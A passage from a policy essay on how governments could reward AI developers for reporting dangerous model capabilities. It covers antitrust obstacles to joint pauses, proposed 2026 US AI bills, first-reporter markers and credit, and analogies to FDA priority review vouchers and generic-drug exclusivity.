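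Developers could argue that they had paused for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, on the ground that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court saw this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to pursue.

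To make a pause work, developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, ways to verify compliance and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features are also the evidence that an agreement exists. Antitrust lawyers would advise private companies against agreeing to a rule that binds rivals before anyone has found a dangerous capability.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when they cross specified capability thresholds. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring. They could still face antitrust claims if they agreed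 among themselves to do more than the law required.

Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. That worry is especially strong here because a joint pause could benefit whichever developer is ahead. A mandate leaves the decision to pause to someone who isn't competing.

### Would the new federal rules bind rivals?

The United States did not have such a mandate in 2026. On June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. As Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains, the government decides which models qualify with classified tests of their cyber capabilities, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing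 or approval. It also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can identify and fix software flaws. A's report might therefore help B patch its systems, but the order provides no way to restrict B's model.

By December, Congress had several stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The paper does not describe a provision in any of the three that would automatically extend a finding about one developer's model to other developers.

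The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting frontier models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to BillTrack50's summary of the July version. The text of that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition concerns a particular developer and its model. If developer A reported a dangerous capability, the Secretary would presumably need a separate case for restricting developer B, though A's finding could be part of it. "Foreseeable" might cover a model of similar scale built by similar methods, but B would no doubt dispute that reading.

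The same text partly addresses the argument Anthropic made about Fable 5. It does not count information as a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use that exception just because rival models give the same answers. This helps a regulator that wants to act against several developers at once, since each could otherwise cite the others' models. Another clause makes this slightly less clear, because help with building a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's public model already makes that help available.

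Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the July bill's two lead sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the new text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR proposal would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If developer A reported a dangerous capability, the regulator could look for the same capability when developer B applied for its next licence. That would hold B back from selling the model, but perhaps not from using it internally to pull ahead.

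SAFE AI comes closest to an equal restriction. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which suggests action against particular models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what companies put into developing them. If CAISI set the same limits for every company after A's report, B would have to slow down too.

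The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. After a report from A, they could test B's model for the same capability, which would settle most arguments over whether the two models were similar. They would also make concealment riskier. But most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Until then, the government would be best equipped to act against one company at a time.

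How much a restriction discourages reporting depends heavily on what triggers it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make developers submit covered models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before release, or 60 if the agency needs longer. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Every covered model would face this review, with or without a report, so reporting would disadvantage A less than if the report itself triggered the review. But if the agency found a problem in A's model, its recommendations would apply to that model and not to B's.

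The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, these incidents must occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. A capability found in a company's own tests would therefore not trigger the Act, and even the Hugging Face break-in might not have, because it began in a test of an unreleased model. A House bill introduced on June 25 fits the problem better in one respect, because it would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

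For a developer deciding whether to report, the main proposals compare as follows:

| Measure | How the government could restrict a model | Likely effect of A's report on B |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | no power to restrict; review is voluntary | none |
| FRONTIER (July text) | emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk | evidence towards a separate case against B |
| MONITOR | refusal of a licence | closer scrutiny of B's next model |
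| SAFE AI | tests before internal use or release, emergency orders, limits on growth | tests of B's model, and perhaps common limits |
| American AI Security Act | review of up to 60 days before release | none on the length of B's review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | shutdown order after an incident | none if A found the capability in testing |

Tam notes in *United States* that none of the federal proposals had become law as of late November. If a US developer had reported a dangerous capability then, any restriction on its rivals would have been at the government's discretion.

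### Foreign developers and published models

Even a law that bound every American developer would not cover all of A's competitors. Suppose American rivals make up 80% of A's competition, the restriction binds all of them fully, and a rival is 90% likely to report if A doesn't. With the earlier figures, the reward and penalty for A would have to total more than 85. If American rivals make up only half of A's competition, the total would have to be more than 197.5.

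The July FRONTIER text covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. The government could probably keep such a company out of the US market but not stop it from training a model in China. MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act, a narrower bill, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private customers could still use those models while A's was restricted.

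The Fable 5 order left Anthropic's foreign competitors unrestricted and also cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, whom those competitors were then free to serve. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that countries that see Washington limit access to leading models have a strong incentive to build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. A few weeks is probably too short for much of that to happen, but repeated such orders could gradually reduce the share of the competition that US law can reach.

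Smaller developers could escape too, at home or abroad. Under the FRONTIER text, a model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The duty to publish a safety framework applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. These thresholds keep the burden off companies that are unlikely to build anything dangerous. But training methods improve, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing power each year. Under the July text, the regulator must take such advances into account but can only raise the thresholds, not lower them. A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations when A reported it might need half that a year or two later, and a model trained with half as many operations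 would fall outside the law.

Published models are even harder to restrict. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned during training, and anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't take them back, so an order like the one against Fable 5 would achieve little. Users can also remove safeguards by retraining the model. If a published model already has the capability A has found, restricting A does little to reduce the danger and mostly just makes A lose customers.

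The regulator has its best chance to act before a model's weights are published. The July FRONTIER text treats a decision to release the weights of an existing frontier model as a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That gives the government some warning, but equal restriction could tempt a developer to publish early. If B learned that A had reported a dangerous capability and expected the restriction to reach its own model, it could publish the weights first, and the model could not then be recalled. To prevent this, the regulator would have to bar B from releasing the weights by the time B heard about the report.

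## Establishing who was first and giving credit for it

Restricting every developer equally doesn't give any of them a reason to report first. Rewarding the first one to report might, but only if the regulator can tell who was first. In a cartel case, prosecutors can check whether anyone has already reported the same conspiracy, but AI developers may find similar capabilities within weeks of one another, with incomplete evidence, and disagree about whether they have found the same capability.

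### A marker for AI findings

A regulator could adapt the antitrust marker, which holds a company's place in the queue while it gathers evidence:

1. The developer files a dated claim. It identifies the model and the capability, and attaches the results so far and a list of tests still to run.
2. The regulator checks whether an earlier claim covers the same capability, and gives the developer a receipt with its place in the queue. It doesn't tell rivals about the claim.
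3. The developer has a fixed period, say 30 days, to finish its tests. The regulator or an outside laboratory repeats the most important ones.
4. If the tests confirm the capability, the claim counts from the day of filing. If they don't, or if the developer misses the deadline, the next developer in the queue moves up.

Thirty days would have been enough for OpenAI to reach its firm finding on Astra. Biology tests that involve laboratory work can take much longer, so the regulator would need to grant extensions to developers that are clearly making progress.

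For centuries, scientists have used sealed claims to prove later that they were first without revealing what they had found. In 1610, Galileo announced what he had seen of Saturn as an anagram. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but changes if anyone alters a single word. However, a report is meant to warn the regulator, and a hash alone would not do that. A developer could also file hashes of many contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. The regulator should therefore be able to read the report while it is kept secret from rivals.

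### Rules to settle in advance

The regulator would have to define "the same capability" before anyone files a report. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had developed an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical method. Both teams would count as first if the regulator defined a capability by its method, but only one would if it defined a capability by its result.

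Defining a capability by its result seems better, because the harm is much the same whichever method an attacker uses. But if the definition is as broad as "Critical in cybersecurity", the first claim could prevent every later cyber finding from earning a reward, even a very different one. If it is too narrow, a developer could split one finding into ten claims. A published list of specific harmful results would avoid most of these problems, though the regulator would still have to rule case by case on unlisted capabilities.

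The second rule concerns precautionary reports, in which a developer says only that it can't rule a capability out. Suppose developer A could file such a report on day 0 and has firm evidence on day 25, while developer B has firm evidence on day 20. If only firm findings count toward being first, A gains nothing by filing early, and the regulator first hears of the danger on day 20. If precautionary reports also count, the regulator hears on day 0. But current tests can rarely rule a capability out, so every developer might then file a claim for every new model. A reasonable compromise would be to require at least one worrying result on a test that the regulator has specified.

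Ties also need a rule. In 2026 two teams used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to solve the same open problem in quantum cryptography. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that the teams submitted their papers three hours apart and were considering merging them. Scientific American points out that neither paper had been peer reviewed. A large reward that depended on those three hours would go to whichever team happened to finish writing sooner.

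Outsiders, such as customers, may discover what a model can do before its developer does, which also makes it harder to establish who was first. A regulator could copy Type A leniency and give the reward only if it has not already heard about the capability from someone else.

### How software security gives credit

The reward for reporting first could simply be credit. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the company responsible. The company fixes the flaw, then publishes a notice that names the finder. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Most pay only the first person to report a given flaw, however much work others put into duplicate reports.

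Duplicate discoveries are common enough to matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* describes PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web. The security firm Calif found them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. In a bounty programme, the second finder has to take the company's word that somebody else was first, and the company saves money by saying so, which gives an AI regulator good reason to issue dated receipts.

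The comparison between security research and AI has a serious weakness. A security researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product gets the credit, while the company that made the product gets the embarrassment. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model gets both the credit and the embarrassment.

### What scientists lose by coming second

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that scientists' bitter quarrels over who was first come from the way science works and not just from vanity. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them and receive recognition in return. Even modest people join these disputes, as do colleagues with nothing to gain.

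The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what a team loses by coming second in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps them confidential until publication. In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein looked for cases where a second team had deposited a structure of the same protein before the first team's became public. The second team had therefore finished most of the work without seeing the first team's result.

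Coming second does much less harm in science than in a bug bounty. The teams that lost these races were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They also received 20% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the two teams' total. Losing had only modest effects on careers, although structural biologists expected it to do more harm than it did.

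Scientists still rush to be first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure, and compared this with objective measures of the finished structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams solved their structures faster but with lower quality.

Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at groups of researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first. In those groups the link between importance and poor quality was much weaker, which suggests that competition caused much of the problem. They put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the data bank opened in 1971.

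A reward for AI developers could also encourage rushed work, leaving the poorest evidence on the capabilities that matter most. A marker helps because it lets a developer file first and test properly afterwards. But the more evidence the regulator demands before accepting a claim, the more the developer has to rush before filing.

### Sharing credit between close finishers

Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for publishing second. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has been willing to consider a paper for up to six months after a rival team publishes the same finding. EMBO Press journals don't reject a paper because a competing one appears during review. The second paper still has value because it independently confirms the first.

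An AI regulator could similarly treat all developers that file within 30 days of the first as joint finders. Suppose a reward is worth $100 million, and developer A could file now or spend ten more days on tests. Each day, developer B has a 4% chance of filing if it hasn't already.

- **The first developer takes everything.** There is a 34% chance that B files during those ten days, so waiting costs A an average of $34 million.
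- **Joint finders split the reward equally.** Filing now is worth about $65 million to A, because B will probably file within the next 30 days and take half. Waiting is worth about $60 million. The extra tests therefore cost A only $5 million.

Sharing the reward removes most of the pressure to skip tests, but A expects $65 million instead of $100 million, so the government might have to offer more to get A to report at all. Credit is easier to share than money, because two developers named as joint finders may each get more than half the recognition a sole finder would get.

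Developer B must not be able to wait for news of developer A's report and then file its own. The Protein Data Bank races avoided this problem because both teams deposited their work before either result was public. A regulator could ask each developer to file a hash of its test records every week. If B later claimed to have found the capability independently, it could disclose the records and prove that they predated A's report. Until then, B would keep its test results private.

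### What credit is worth to an AI developer

Credit could help a developer with its customers, staff and government. A bank might prefer a supplier that finds its own problems and admits them. Staff may care even more. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A company that reported promptly might find it easier to keep such people. Officials might also give it the benefit of the doubt in a later dispute, which might have helped Anthropic in June.

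A customer who hears that a model can break into hardened systems may not want to let it near their own systems. But the report can also advertise the developer by showing that its model is exceptionally powerful. And since the first developer to build a capability has the best chance of reporting it first, credit for reporting could easily become a reward for building it first. A regulator could reduce this problem by also publishing how quickly each developer reported after its first worrying test. A developer that built the capability six months later but reported it within a day would then look better than a leader that waited a month.

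Credit is part of the reward, R, in the earlier calculation. It might be enough to make reporting worthwhile if the restriction binds everyone and a rival is likely to report, but it seems unlikely to be enough if the restriction binds only the reporter.

### The encryption disclosures of November 2026

Anthropic tested the value of this kind of credit on November 30, 2026, when it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper contained an algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that in theory attacks the mathematics behind two US government standards. The attack poses no practical threat because, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. In a statement quoted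 in iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, Anthropic said the work had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. It had already shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government.

OpenAI also published a statement on November 30, but it was about limits on superintelligence, not encryption. The same day, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to The Free Press Journal, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

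On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use today. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA wanted operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

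OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, published the same day with Anthropic, Google and five other companies, supports the government's advice but doesn't mention any finding or who made it. Anthropic's lattice result has a public date, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI made its own encryption finding or who warned the government first.

The private warnings may well have been the more important ones. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) thought it unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's research, but a US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. If that is right, Anthropic got public credit for a result that endangered nobody, while whoever found the more urgent problem got none. But Anthropic could also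 be one of the unnamed companies.

Anthropic won some admiration. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people who use the best AI models to try to break cryptography should be encouraged. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who had reviewed the findings, called the result "deeply remarkable".

Alarm began before anyone was credited with the discovery. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) adds that some experts blamed the lack of information for undue panic online and in boardrooms. Toby Murray of the University of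 Melbourne, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, saw little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long.

Nothing published by December 2 suggests that being first brought Anthropic more customers or better treatment from the government, although two days is too short to tell. The result also gave the government no obvious reason to restrict the company. The episode therefore shows that a developer will disclose partly for credit when disclosure has little downside. It is weak evidence of whether a developer would disclose a finding that could set its work back by months.

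### When credit gives away the secret

Naming the first developer to find a capability also reveals to its rivals that the capability is within reach, which can be enough to start them working on it. When OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had started after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

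Hiding the details of a capability may not help for long. In spring 2026 Google found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of encryption with fewer resources. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, a personal blog post by extrasmall0, explains that Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that it had the method without revealing what it was. About two months later, EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* reported that others had worked out the hidden improvement. Amateurs were also using AI systems to look for further improvements, with a program that checked whether each attempt worked. A public proof can therefore give rivals a target and even a way to measure their progress.

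If developer B reads an announcement of developer A's finding and tests its own model for the same capability, the regulator may get a second report sooner. But B might instead train its next model to have the capability, and criminals can also read the announcement.

If the regulator restricts A and B equally, it can't keep the discovery completely secret, because it can't order B to stop without telling it roughly why. It could still withhold A's name and the details of the tests, but the Anthropic rumours show how hard even that might be. Cryptographers learned of the result around the time of a mid-November workshop, and a web page announcing a "forthcoming statement" from the reviewers added to the speculation before the papers came out.

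### Warning defenders first and giving credit later

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a way to control who learns about "dual-use" capabilities, which can help people do harm as well as good. A developer, government tester, outside researcher or anyone else who found a worrying capability would report it to a single coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious it was and pass the report to the agencies and companies best placed to defend against it, so that they could prepare before the information spread more widely.

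The proposal borrowed from software security, where the company responsible for a flaw gets time to fix it before the public learns of it. The proposal was for an early-warning system rather than a contest, so it didn't need to establish who was first.

The December warnings followed a roughly similar order. AI companies told the government, and some defenders heard more than the public did. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the internet infrastructure company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but said it could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

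A regulator could delay credit to fit this sequence. It would immediately give A a dated receipt and warn defenders without naming A. After the defenders had time to act, it would publish A's name, the date of the report and a general description of the capability. A maximum delay of perhaps six months would assure A that the credit was coming. If A discounts the future by 3% a month, as in an earlier example, a six-month delay makes the credit worth about 16% less. Staff who worked on the report and officials who received it would know from the start that A had made it, so A's credit with them would lose even less value.

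This works best for dangers that defenders can fix. Once a software flaw has a patch and most users have installed it, publishing the details does much less harm. No comparable fix exists for knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so the regulator might never be able to publish more than the developer's name, the date and the general field, biology.

The regulator should also publish credits on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, because an unexpected announcement would start rumours. If B goes public with the same capability while A is still waiting, the regulator should be free to release A's date early. Otherwise A would have a reason to leak its report before a rival could take the credit.

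## Giving the first reporter extra time or lighter rules

Public credit costs a government almost nothing, but it probably won't persuade a developer to report if the developer expects to be the only one restricted. A government could also offer regulatory relief, meaning a lighter duty, a smaller penalty or protection from liability in return for a report. Or it could give back some of the time that the first reporter loses to a restriction.

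Loosening the rules for the first developer to report is risky because that developer may have the most dangerous model. A cartel member that confesses also has to leave the cartel, so prosecutors who spare it give up only punishment for the past. An AI model can still do harm after it is reported. If the regulator loosens the rules on that model as a reward, it gives up the protection it wanted from the report.

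### Five possible rewards

| Reward | What the reporter gains | Who bears the cost | Does it weaken control of the reported model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time to add new safeguards | lower costs and uninterrupted sales | the public | yes |
| Earlier review when restrictions lift | a shorter wait | developers further back in the queue | no, if the tests stay the same |
| A head start on release | a period without competition | rivals and customers | only if the reporter may release before its safeguards are ready |
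| A smaller fine | money, if it has broken a rule | the public, through weaker deterrence | no |
| Protection from liability | lower damages | people the model harms | yes, if it covers future harm |

Extra time to comply is the worst of these. Suppose a new rule requires monitoring that adds 20% to the computing power a model needs, which is about what OpenAI expects its own monitoring to add. If developer A spends $500 million a month on computing for its model, two extra months would save it $200 million. But for those two months, the model that caused the alarm would be in use without the required monitoring. A regulator could more safely give A extra time for formal documentation, though A would gain much less from that.

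Reviewing the first reporter's safeguards earlier is safer than giving it extra time or lighter rules, because every developer still has to pass the same tests. Suppose three developers need the regulator to check their safeguards before a restriction lifts. Each check takes four weeks, and the regulator normally picks the order at random, so a developer waits eight weeks on average. If the first reporter goes to the front, it waits four weeks and the other two wait ten on average. However, the regulator can offer this reward only if it doesn't have enough staff to check all three developers at once.

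A smaller fine is the reward closest to leniency, because it reduces the penalty for past conduct and leaves the restriction on the model in place. It doesn't help a developer that has obeyed the rules, so it would mainly benefit companies that had skipped a required test or missed a deadline.

Protection from liability can make a developer less careful. Say A's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million safeguard would halve that chance. If A has to pay for all the harm, the safeguard saves it 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million, so A buys it. If the law caps A's damages at $2 billion as a reward for reporting, the safeguard saves A only $10 million, and A no longer has a financial reason to buy it.

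Antitrust law mostly avoids this problem, because a company granted leniency avoids triple damages but still has to compensate its own customers. An AI law could likewise spare the first reporter punitive damages, or stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, while leaving it liable for ordinary compensation. The law could also forgive only harm that happened before the report, but if nobody outside the company has used the model, there is probably no such harm.

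### Relief on other duties or later models

One answer to the central difficulty is to keep the reported model under full control. The developer could instead get relief from duties unrelated to the danger, such as licence fees or routine filings, or relief for its later models.

Relief from unrelated duties is fairly safe, but it may be too small to matter. In the opening example, A lost $6 billion more by reporting and being restricted alone than it expected to lose by staying silent. If routine filings cost A $20 million a year, a two-year exemption would cover less than 1% of the difference. More expensive duties, such as protecting users' privacy, usually exist for a good reason, and waiving them to reward A would harm the people they protect.

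Relief on later models could be worth much more, but it is also more dangerous. A developer's next frontier model usually builds on the last one and can do more. If A's current model can break into hardened systems, the next one probably can too, so a lighter safety standard for it would only postpone the problem by a few months. The regulator could limit the relief to small models well below the dangerous level, but these already face few rules.

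A faster review of the next model is more promising than a lighter one, because the developer saves time and the regulator can still refuse permission if the model fails its tests. American drug law has offered a similar reward for almost twenty years.

### What priority review vouchers achieved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, gives priority review vouchers to companies that develop certain drugs unlikely to earn much money. Congress created the vouchers in 2007 for drugs against tropical diseases. It extended them to drugs for rare childhood diseases in 2012 and, in 2016, to treatments for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents.

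A company receives the voucher when the FDA approves its drug. It can sell the voucher to another company or use it for a later drug of its choice, which the FDA then aims to review in six months instead of ten. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) points out that the drug that gets the faster review is not the one the voucher was awarded for. Sanofi, for example, used a voucher awarded for a childhood disease drug to speed up the review of a cholesterol drug for adults, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation.

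Priority review does not change the standard of evidence for approval, according to *Drug Development* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Vouchers have sold for large but widely varying sums. In the GAO data, one sold for $67.5 million in fiscal year 2014 and another for $350 million a year later, while sales between February 2017 and September 2019 brought $80 million to $130 million. The childhood-disease programme lapsed in December 2024. BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M as Program’s Renewal Languishes* (2026) describes a $200 million sale during the gap, the highest price in almost a decade, which scarcity may have helped to raise. Congress renewed the programme in February 2026, as BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* (2026) reports, but prices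 have stayed at around $200 million. In October, Ultragenyx (2026) announced a sale for $203 million, within a week of another that Stocktwits' *Ultragenyx Lands $210M Deal To Sell FDA Priority Review Voucher* reports was for $210 million.

It is much less clear that vouchers led companies to develop more of the drugs Congress wanted. GAO found only three studies that had drawn conclusions about this, one for each programme:

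- **Tropical diseases.** A 2017 study found no associated increase in drugs starting clinical trials. Their share of all drugs in development fell slightly after the programme began.
- **Rare childhood diseases.** A 2019 study found no increase in new drugs starting trials either. But eligible drugs were more likely than drugs for rare adult diseases to advance from the first phase of trials to the second, and they moved through all three phases faster.
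- **Biological and other threats.** A 2018 study found that 25 of the 26 treatments in trials already had direct or indirect public support, and its authors thought other incentives would work better.

Drug companies were more positive. All seven that GAO spoke to called vouchers a factor in their decisions, although only one called them pivotal. Companies that receive vouchers have an interest in praising them, but the studies may also have been done too early to measure the full effect, since drugs take more than a decade to develop on average.

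Some companies collected vouchers for work they would have done anyway. RAPS notes that the first six drugs to win vouchers for childhood diseases were all in development before the programme began. A reward for AI reports could be wasted in the same way. OpenAI, for example, went public about Astra without a voucher. But the childhood-disease study suggests that a reward can speed up work already under way. A reward might be worth having if it brought reports forward by even a few weeks.

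Faster reviews also take up a regulator's time. The FDA told GAO that the childhood-disease vouchers had put a substantial strain on its staff, though they accounted for less than 1% of its reviews in any year. Companies must give 90 days' notice and pay an extra fee, about $2.5 million in 2019, but the FDA said this may not be enough to have the right specialists available. A new AI regulator might review only a few frontier models a year, so one voucher could take many of its best testers away from a more dangerous model.

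The value of the reward would also depend on how long reviews take. The American AI Security Act would limit reviews before release to 60 days, so a voucher could save no more than two months, though that is still a lot of time between close rivals.

Developers would also need to believe that the reward will still exist when they want to use it. In July 2025 the FDA launched a separate voucher for drugs that serve national priorities. Anonymous sources told BioSpace that the FDA had quietly stopped advancing new applications by November 2026 (*FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, 2026). The FDA replied that work under the programme was continuing. The official who introduced it left in May, and the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since. An AI developer would be wise to discount a promise that depends on one official's support, so Congress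 would do better to write the reward into law.

Drug law also rewards testing. *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers* explains that a company can get six more months of protection from competition if it studies its drug in children. The company doesn't need a good result to qualify. An AI regulator could similarly give faster reviews to developers that test for dangerous capabilities more thoroughly than the law requires, whatever they find. In one respect, this may suit AI better than a reward for reporting, which gives nothing to a developer whose tests find nothing.

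### How first generic challengers held up their rivals

The closest thing to a head start in drug law is the 180 days of exclusivity for generic drugs (cheaper copies of brand-name medicines) under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Unlike the vouchers, this exclusivity rewards only whoever comes first.

A brand-name company lists the patents on its drug with the FDA. A generic company that doesn't want to wait for them to expire can apply for approval and declare that the patents are invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe them. The brand-name company then usually sues, and if it sues within 45 days, the FDA normally has to delay approval for up to 30 months. Challenging a patent is therefore slow and expensive, and if the challenge succeeds, every other generic company benefits too.

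The law makes the challenge worthwhile by rewarding the first company to file a substantially complete application with such a declaration. For 180 days after that company's generic goes on sale, the FDA won't approve generics from companies that filed similar challenges later. The first generic competes mainly with the brand-name drug, so it can charge much more than it could with ten rivals. This delays sales for later generic companies and keeps prices higher for patients, but patients also get a generic years earlier than they otherwise would.

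Under the original law, the 180 days began when the first company started selling its generic or when a court ruled against the patent. If neither happened, the period never started, and every later company had to wait. Brand-name companies soon saw that they could delay all of them by paying the first company.

In 1997 Hoechst Marion Roussel, the maker of the heart drug Cardizem CD, agreed to pay the first challenger, Andrx, $40 million a year to keep its generic off the market after the FDA approved it. Hoechst paid almost $90 million before the arrangement ended in 1999. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the agreement violated antitrust law. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that such payments can be illegal under antitrust law even when they settle a real patent dispute.

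Congress changed the rules in December 2003. A first challenger now forfeits its exclusivity if it does any of the following:

- fails to bring its generic to market in time;
- withdraws its application or drops its challenge to the patents;
- fails to get tentative approval within 30 months, unless the FDA's own requirements changed;
- makes an agreement about the drug that a court or the Federal Trade Commission finally rules anticompetitive;
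- still hasn't used its exclusivity when all the relevant patents expire.

If every first challenger forfeits, the exclusivity disappears and the next company in line does not inherit it.

The deadline for going to market is the later of two dates. The first is 75 days after the FDA approves the generic or 30 months after the application, whichever comes first. The second is 75 days after the patents are defeated, for example by a final court ruling. If the first challenger settles its case and nobody else wins one, the second date may never arrive, in which case the deadline never takes effect. Later challengers can bring their own cases to trigger the second date, but this takes time and money.

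Under the same law, all companies that file on the first day share the exclusivity. Before this, people camped outside an FDA building, sometimes for weeks, to file their company's application first. The FDA often knows in advance when the first filing day will be, so ties are common. When several companies share the 180 days, they compete with one another and each earns less. AI developers that tied for finding a capability would likewise have to share a reward.

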